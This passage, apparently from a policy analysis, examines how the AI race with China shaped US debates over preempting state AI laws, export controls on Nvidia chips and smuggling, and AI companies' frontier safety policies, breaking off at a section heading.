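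- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers would draft a law to preempt state rules, leaving alone child safety, most rules on data centres and the states' own use of AI.

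The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Trump complained that it might force models to produce false results, an objection that has little to do with China.

### Why the Senate and the White House reached different decisions

Senators who opposed the moratorium did not generally deny that the United States was racing China. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the 99–1 amendment with her, accepted much of the race argument but rejected a ban on state laws without a federal replacement. Blackburn said that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." In March 2026 she proposed "one federal rulebook for AI", which her office said would help America win the global AI race, according to Biometric Update. Cantwell also wanted a federal framework that would speed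 up American leadership, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Republican populists attacked the moratorium for a different reason. On Steve Bannon's podcast, the conservative activist Mike Davis called it "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to an Associated Press story published by Cheddar. Davis had an obvious reason to emphasise his own part, but Trump indeed "never said anything specific about" the moratorium, according to Axios (2025), though Lutnick publicly supported it.

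That silence mattered because Republicans held 53 Senate seats and could lose only three votes. Senators also faced pressure from governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their states' laws, and from rural states that wanted their broadband money. By November Trump had taken Sacks's side, and he could issue an executive order without a vote in Congress.

### Courts, Congress and the midterms in 2026

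Colorado replaced its AI law, the administration's main target, before any judge ruled on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both gone to court over the law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker version based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had been uneasy about the law since he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

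In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency lacks that power. The argument that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce has also been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

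Legislators in other states, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require independent audits of whether frontier developers follow their own safety policies. By June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state.

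That month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law. It would impose some safety duties and block certain state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

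The industry's election spending did not produce a friendlier Congress. By the morning after the November midterms, the side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports another setback for Leading the Future's cause. These results were not a vote on preemption, because Democrats did well in general and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres.

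As of early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law blocking state AI rules, and no court had accepted the administration's theory. Trahan was now proposing to let states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. That might win over Democrats, who take control of the House in January, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they had asked for. States were also using the powers they already had. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

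### Critics in both parties, and the polls

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote an essay calling it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Murphy had visited AI companies and investors in Silicon Valley, and an aide told Axios they had argued that everything was worth it to beat China. Murphy concluded that the companies were racing one another to market rather than racing China. That may be true, but state laws might still slow them down. Murphy also wanted American companies to dominate the market, and argued that they needed regulation to do it.

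Dorsey (2025), a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, reached a similar conclusion in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*. She argues that China can order people to use AI, whereas Americans must first trust it. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States said AI products did more good than harm. Three in four people also said safeguards such as regulation would make them more willing to trust AI. People's predictions about themselves are weak evidence of how they will behave, and Chinese enthusiasm may have little to do with regulation. Dorsey does not oppose preemption in principle, but she wants Congress to pass federal standards before it overrides conflicting state laws.

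She also cites a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed adding AI preemption to the defence bill and 19% supported it. Asked what Congress should prioritise, 90% chose protecting children from chatbot harms over "advancing and subsidizing the AI industry". The second question was almost bound to get a lopsided answer, because few people would choose subsidies over children's safety.

Gallup tested the trade-off more fairly in spring 2025, in a survey with a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. People could choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question did not mention China or whether the rules should come from the federal government or the states.

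### Whether fifty sets of rules would slow American developers

The executive order gives no estimate of what the patchwork of state AI laws costs. The best-known figure for a similar problem comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent of the think tank that opposed the 2023 pause. In 2022 it estimated that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy over $1 trillion in ten years. That estimate assumed every state would pass its own law, but only about twenty had done so by 2025, and most of them had copied the same template. Most of the cost would also fall on ordinary businesses, which have little influence on who builds the best AI model.

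Very few state laws deal with frontier models. When the Senate voted in July 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason. Many concerned deepfakes or government use of AI, and none of those in force required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. California's law now does, New York's soon will, and Illinois could become the third state if its bill becomes law. The California and New York laws are similar enough that a developer can use much of the same paperwork for both and satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

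The Commerce Department expected Biden's reporting rule to take about 333 hours of work a year. If all fifty states required separate reports that each took as much work, a developer would need 16,650 hours a year, or about eight full-time employees. In a company of 2,000 people, that is 0.4% of working time, and if progress slowed in proportion, the company would lose about a day and a half each year. This calculation covers only paperwork. If states banned the release of risky models and defined the risk differently, the strictest state could delay a release nationwide, and that delay could be much longer.

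Start-ups have a better case, since a small company that sells hiring software or a chatbot may need a lawyer to compare the rules of many states. But California's and New York's frontier laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The patchwork argument is therefore strongest for companies that are not competing with DeepSeek or Moonshot to build the most capable model.

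Trump's claim about China is only partly right. Chinese companies do seek approval from one government, but China has no single AI law either, and provincial offices handle part of the registration process under its national rules. Shanghai and Shenzhen have had their own AI regulations since 2022, which are mostly meant to promote the industry. No American state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so an American company needs none of the fifty approvals Trump described.

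His prediction that China would "easily catch us" without a federal standard has not come true so far. Congress passed no such standard in the following year, and states added more laws. The best Chinese models were about eight months behind when he signed the order and still up to nine months behind in November 2026.

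## Export controls on AI chips

On December 8, 2025, three days before he signed the order against state AI laws, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there. Trump had warned a few weeks earlier that state laws would let China catch up, yet he was offering Chinese companies the equipment they most lacked. His advisers argued that the chip sales, like blocking state laws, would help the United States win.

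Both sides of the debate over chip export controls make the race argument, whereas in the debates over privacy laws and safety tests it came mostly from one side. Supporters say the controls keep China behind. Opponents say they push China to build its own chips, which it will then sell to the rest of the world.

### The two race arguments

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for the controls. It argues that Chinese developers have excellent engineers, cheap energy and plenty of data but too few chips. They have stayed within several months of American companies by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. If Washington closed those routes, the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic thinks a longer lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions and governments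 hesitate to require them.

Anthropic also answers two common objections in the paper. The first is that controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that China started its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls and still has not caught up. The second is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which require chips.

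Anthropic's forecast of the lead is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI finds, that advantage amounts to a lead of about 16 months. MIRI estimates that the compute needed falls faster, which would shorten the lead to 7 to 10 months, hardly more than the gap today.

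The paper's claim that most gains in AI have historically come from using more compute is weaker than the rest of its argument. Anthropic's own Jared Kaplan credits algorithms with more of the recent progress, though he agrees that developers need compute to find better ones. Anthropic also has an interest in export controls, because Chinese companies compete with it for customers and would compete with it for scarce chips.

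Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the opposite case, based on software. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips. Huang says about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argues that if they can't buy from Nvidia, they will use chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, fix the faults in Huawei's software and publish open-weight models that run best on its hardware. Huawei could then sell the whole package abroad. Nvidia would lose a market that Huang valued at $50 billion, and with it some of the money for designing better chips.

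David Sacks made a similar case inside the White House. He measured success by market share, and said the United States would have won if most of the world used American chips and models in five years. In July 2025 he defended sales of weaker chips to China as a way to stop Huawei from growing large in a protected home market and then competing abroad.

The two sides are partly talking about different races. Anthropic cares most about who has the most capable model, while Huang and Sacks care most about whose hardware the world uses. Anthropic also wants to export American AI to friendly countries, so the main disagreement is over whether selling Nvidia's chips to China would help Chinese developers more than it would hurt Huawei.

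### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2024

US controls began with chipmaking machines in 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced equipment to China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. On October 7 the Commerce Department began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted more of the machinery for making them.

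The 2022 rule applied to chips that reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing power, which the department calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and often have to wait for one another's results.

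The controls applied only to chips that reached both the processing power and connection speed limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections alone. It made the H800, a version of its H100 with connections less than half as fast. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers rewrote low-level software so that the chips would spend less time waiting for data.

In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed test, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which further limits could apply. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power, but it reads its memory faster. To generate each word or piece of a word in an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but good for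 running them. It became more useful in late 2024, when reasoning models began to generate long reasoning before each answer.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Legal until October 2023 |
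| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Licences case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Restricted |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 3.2 | Made for the Chinese market |

In December 2024 Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had issued most of the controls, told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that US investment in domestic industry mattered more. That month her department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

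### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips at home might get them through another country. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to prevent this with the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy at all. Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, would each have been limited to about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with exceptions for buyers that met security conditions. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. (The government used export law against American models again in June 2026.)

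Nvidia objected that the limits "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would weaken America's position in the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. On the same day, the department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law.

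Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have driven buyers to Huawei, but it could have done so only if Huawei had chips to spare. Withdrawing the rule also left fewer checks on sales to Southeast Asia. The companies at the centre of the 2026 smuggling scandal were based in three of the countries the rule would have limited, though they might have found a way around it.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

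The Trump administration was at first stricter than Biden's. In April 2025 it began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock. In July, after Huang met Trump, the administration promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack." In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The payment is hard to explain on security grounds, because it doesn't make the chips less useful in China.

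Beijing refused to become dependent on American chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged companies from buying it. By October, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Lutnick's plan had assumed that China would buy whatever America offered. Huang could argue that the controls had made Beijing distrust American suppliers, and he would probably be partly right.

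When Trump approved exports of the H200 that December, he asked for 25% of the revenue. In his announcement, he mentioned jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and complained that Biden had made American companies build "degraded" products. He did not mention Huawei, but Bloomberg reported that White House officials had been impressed by Huawei's progress and thought the company could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

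The Commerce Department turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. The department would consider licences case by case for chips with a processing score under 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips. A US laboratory would have to test the chips, and China could receive no more than half the number sold to American customers.

China hesitated again. Its customs officers stopped H200 shipments that month, according to Reuters, before the government allowed some companies to buy the chips with conditions. China was also reportedly requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. These measures protected Huawei and Chinese toolmakers but hurt AI developers, who wanted better chips immediately. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American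 chips "huge, really huge" and did not think imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips helps Chinese AI without weakening Huawei much, which seriously weakens Sacks's argument.

### Whether Huawei could fill the gap

A ban on selling American chips to China would achieve little if Huawei could supply the country anyway. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make differ widely, even within the Trump administration. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025 and that most or all would stay in China. Six months later, White House officials reportedly expected it to make a few million in 2026.

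The higher estimate is hard to believe. Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside its Ascend chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so three million chips would need six million dies, nearly four times Huawei's target. Some of the silicon in Huawei's earlier chips came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC dies through other companies.

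Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic cites his analysis, which is based on the two companies' published plans. McGuire supports the controls, but Huawei's own specifications are consistent with the widening gap he projects. The first Ascend chip it planned for 2026 had a lower processing score than the 910C, while Nvidia's chips were getting much faster.

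Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but it uses roughly four times as much electricity. CloudMatrix may be what impressed the White House. China has plenty of electricity to run such systems, but it can't build many of them without many more chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the United States had exaggerated his company's achievements.

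The same shortage is visible in data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and China may spread its chips more widely. In Epoch's 2025 national data, China had a fifth of America's AI supercomputer capacity, a smaller but still very large gap.

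Huawei's chips have done better at running models than at training them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. But in December 2026, DeepSeek said that its V4.1 Flash model was already handling substantial live traffic on Huawei's newer Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This also helps with training, because it frees Nvidia chips for training the next model.

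Huawei could fill a growing part of the gap, but the claim that it could replace Nvidia in China was wrong for 2025 and 2026. This mattered for the H200 decision because a shipment of 100,000 H200s has about as much processing power as 127,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or a fifth of the number Huawei planned to make in 2026.

### Whether the controls had failed

"All in all, the export control was a failure," Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025. He cited Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which he said had fallen from 95% to 50% under Biden, and the drive and state support that Chinese chipmakers had gained. He was right that Nvidia had lost sales, but the controls were meant to limit China's computing power, so Nvidia's sales to China would also fall if the controls were working.

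A better test is whether Chinese developers have been short of chips, and those best placed to know say they have. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less, citing computing power as one reason. Chinese executives might exaggerate a shortage to win sympathy or subsidies, but they are unlikely to do so to persuade Washington to keep the controls.

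The controls look less successful by the measure that matters most to Anthropic, the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap has not grown steadily since 2023, and it nearly closed when DeepSeek released R1. But R1 is weak evidence against controls in general, because DeepSeek trained it with chips it could buy through a loophole in the 2022 rule, which the US government closed fifteen months before R1 came out.

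Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and blames evasion and distillation for the narrow gap between US and Chinese AI. It may well be right, but this explanation makes its claim difficult to test, because a wider gap would be taken as proof that the controls work, while a persistently narrow one would be taken as a reason to tighten them. A fair test would compare China's progress under the controls with the progress it would have made if it could buy chips freely, which nobody can observe.

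Sacks and Huang also predicted that the controls would make the United States lose the world market. That had not happened by late 2026. If Kessler was right, Huawei had almost nothing to export in 2025. A Malaysian minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips that May, but her office withdrew the announcement within a day or so. Nvidia's revenue rose by about 65% to $216 billion in the financial year ending in January 2026, even though it had lost nearly all its AI chip sales in China. But the prediction was about the long run, and a company that can't meet demand at home may start exporting once it can.

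### Whether chips were being diverted

In the same month that he called the controls a failure, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said one of Nvidia's new systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Sacks made a similar argument in June, saying that server racks were eight feet tall and officials could easily count them. But smugglers could still order servers for a data centre in one country and ship them on to another.

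There was already some evidence of chip smuggling in May 2025. In February, Singapore had charged three men with lying about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. In June, the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The wide range shows that nobody really knew the number, but even the low end implies that smuggling took place.

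The first firm proof came on the day Trump approved the H200, when the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Anthropic notes that prosecutors later charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Those charges are still unproven. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the servers would have held about 60,000 chips, thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

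Anthropic's paper makes two other claims that should be considered separately from smuggling. It cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, a claim no court has examined. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. That was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

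The case that brought Huang before Congress concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that in May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Nvidia stresses that the government had never sent it a formal warning. Huang's public assurance came in the same month as the request, but nothing published so far shows that he knew of the request when he spoke.

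His statements changed considerably once he was under oath:

| Date | What Huang said | Under oath |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | There was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | No |
| December 1, 2026, prepared statement | Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them; Megaspeed had not diverted chips, as far as he knew | Yes |
| December 1, 2026, in questioning | Some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks | Yes |
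| December 3, 2026 | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | Yes |

The prepared statement was narrower than the 2025 assurance. Nvidia could trust all its customers even while the companies they sold to shipped chips to China. Huang gave roughly that explanation to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, blaming a supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies.

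Huang's two days of testimony also differed on why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. On December 1 he did not know or could not recall the reason, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. Two days later he told senators that Megaspeed had prevented Nvidia's staff from inspecting servers still in their boxes, and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had then blocked further sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Between the two days, he may have prepared more or read up on what Teter told the House. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)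 describes Teter's testimony as contradicting Huang's.

None of this proves that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof and was still investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The department was describing a risk, not finding that diversion had taken place. The Justice Department is investigating, but one of its officials told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

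The guilty plea is enough to show that Huang's 2025 claim was wrong, whatever happened at Megaspeed. The hearings did not settle whether he knew it was wrong. He had a reason to say it, since proof of smuggling would have strengthened the case for rules that cost Nvidia money.

Huang also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, a possible conflict of interest. According to the Republican summary, he could not recall whether he had disclosed it under the terms of a security clearance he held at the time. American officials reportedly suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he does not believe this, and Beijing calls it baseless. The government relies heavily on chip companies to check their own customers, and those checks are less reliable if the person in charge has an undisclosed tie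 to a customer.

### What Congress and the administration did in 2026

Before the scandal, Congress had been more willing than Trump to restrict sales but had not managed to do it. Nvidia and Sacks opposed a proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, and in December 2025 Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. The next month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the next defence bill. China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

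By the time Huang testified, both sides of the export control debate in Washington were describing the AI race in almost the same words. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was arguing for tighter controls, said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the same hearing that America "must win the global AI competition", but he wanted Nvidia to be able to sell its older chips in China if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable."

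Huang conceded that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He described new compliance posts and a system called Fleet Intelligence, meant to identify chips and check their location, though he warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills before Congress, would add further controls on exported chips. Once Huang had admitted that smuggling happens, Nvidia could no longer oppose such measures by arguing that there was nothing to track.

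Scott first supported the chip bills on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of the bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Huang's answers can't have persuaded them, though the previous month's scandal may have helped persuade them. At least one conservative, Tiahrt (2026), did not want the additions and asked in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

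The administration's position has changed less. A White House spokesman told Mollman and Feldman that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies", and called this a consistent policy. The policy has been consistent for Blackwell chips but not for the H20, which the administration restricted and then cleared for sale within three months. Meeks asked why officials had not warned Nvidia about Megaspeed, written new rules against smuggling or more carefully vetted applications to sell the H200. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

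Senators also asked about money. A couple of months before Trump approved the H200, either Nvidia or Huang (the Straits Times and the Korea Times differ on which) gave $25 million towards the president's new White House ballroom. Trump also owns millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, in accounts that the White House says are managed by outside institutions. Nobody has shown that the donation or the stock influenced the decision, and officials' mistaken estimate of Huawei's output could explain it without them.

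As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill. In the form Faisal describes, it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses to allow those sales, so the ban would mainly keep it from reversing that policy. Scott had told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut," but the bill would still let Nvidia apply for licences to sell the H200 there.

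## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not protect them well enough. It explained the decision partly with a race argument about other AI developers in general, not China in particular. Because the promise was voluntary, Anthropic both made the argument and decided whether to accept it.

### How the safety policies work

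The promise was part of a frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without strong protection against misuse. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly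 dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises that it would then halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

### The exceptions for competitors

Keeping such a promise could put a company at a disadvantage if a competitor ignores the same danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all allowed for that case. The table includes both the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025 and its 2026 replacement.

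| Policy | What competitors must have done | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own safeguards against that danger | Confirm the facts; judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise; tell the public; stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Failed to adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt them itself | None comparable to OpenAI's |
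| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passed a danger threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | Reduce its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing in particular | Continue without meeting the standard it recommends for the industry | Explain the risks in public reports; get extra approval if competitors' risks are a major part of the case |

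When OpenAI added its exception, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The exception is narrower than the report suggests, because its conditions require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. Two companies with this clause therefore could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But one careless company could still lead all the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

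None of the three companies has announced using its exception. OpenAI would have to announce it, but Google's policy doesn't require an announcement, so outsiders might not notice if Google did less because of its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) said that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen."

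### What Anthropic changed, and why

Under the May 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not secure a model against theft to the required standard, it would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it could. As a last resort, which Anthropic expected to need only rarely, it would withdraw a model from users or delete its weights.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

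In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

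Critics could read the February text as ruling out other pauses. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July version it added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic can therefore still pause alone, but it no longer promises to do so.

Anthropic added new duties in return. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other companies create, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that comparison is a major part of its justification, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

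Competition was only one reason for the change. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they would help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials might give a better answer, but by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also thought a single company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible."

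Those two problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. If nobody can yet build a safeguard, a promise to wait for it could mean stopping for years, and a company with competitors could fall behind during that time. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan emphasized the race more, telling Time in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

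Anthropic's remaining reason was political. It had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but found that they had moved slowly and now prioritized competitiveness. Officials had used race arguments about China to remove federal AI rules and oppose new ones, and Anthropic then cited the lack of government action as a reason to weaken its own rules.

### Whether one company's pause would change anything

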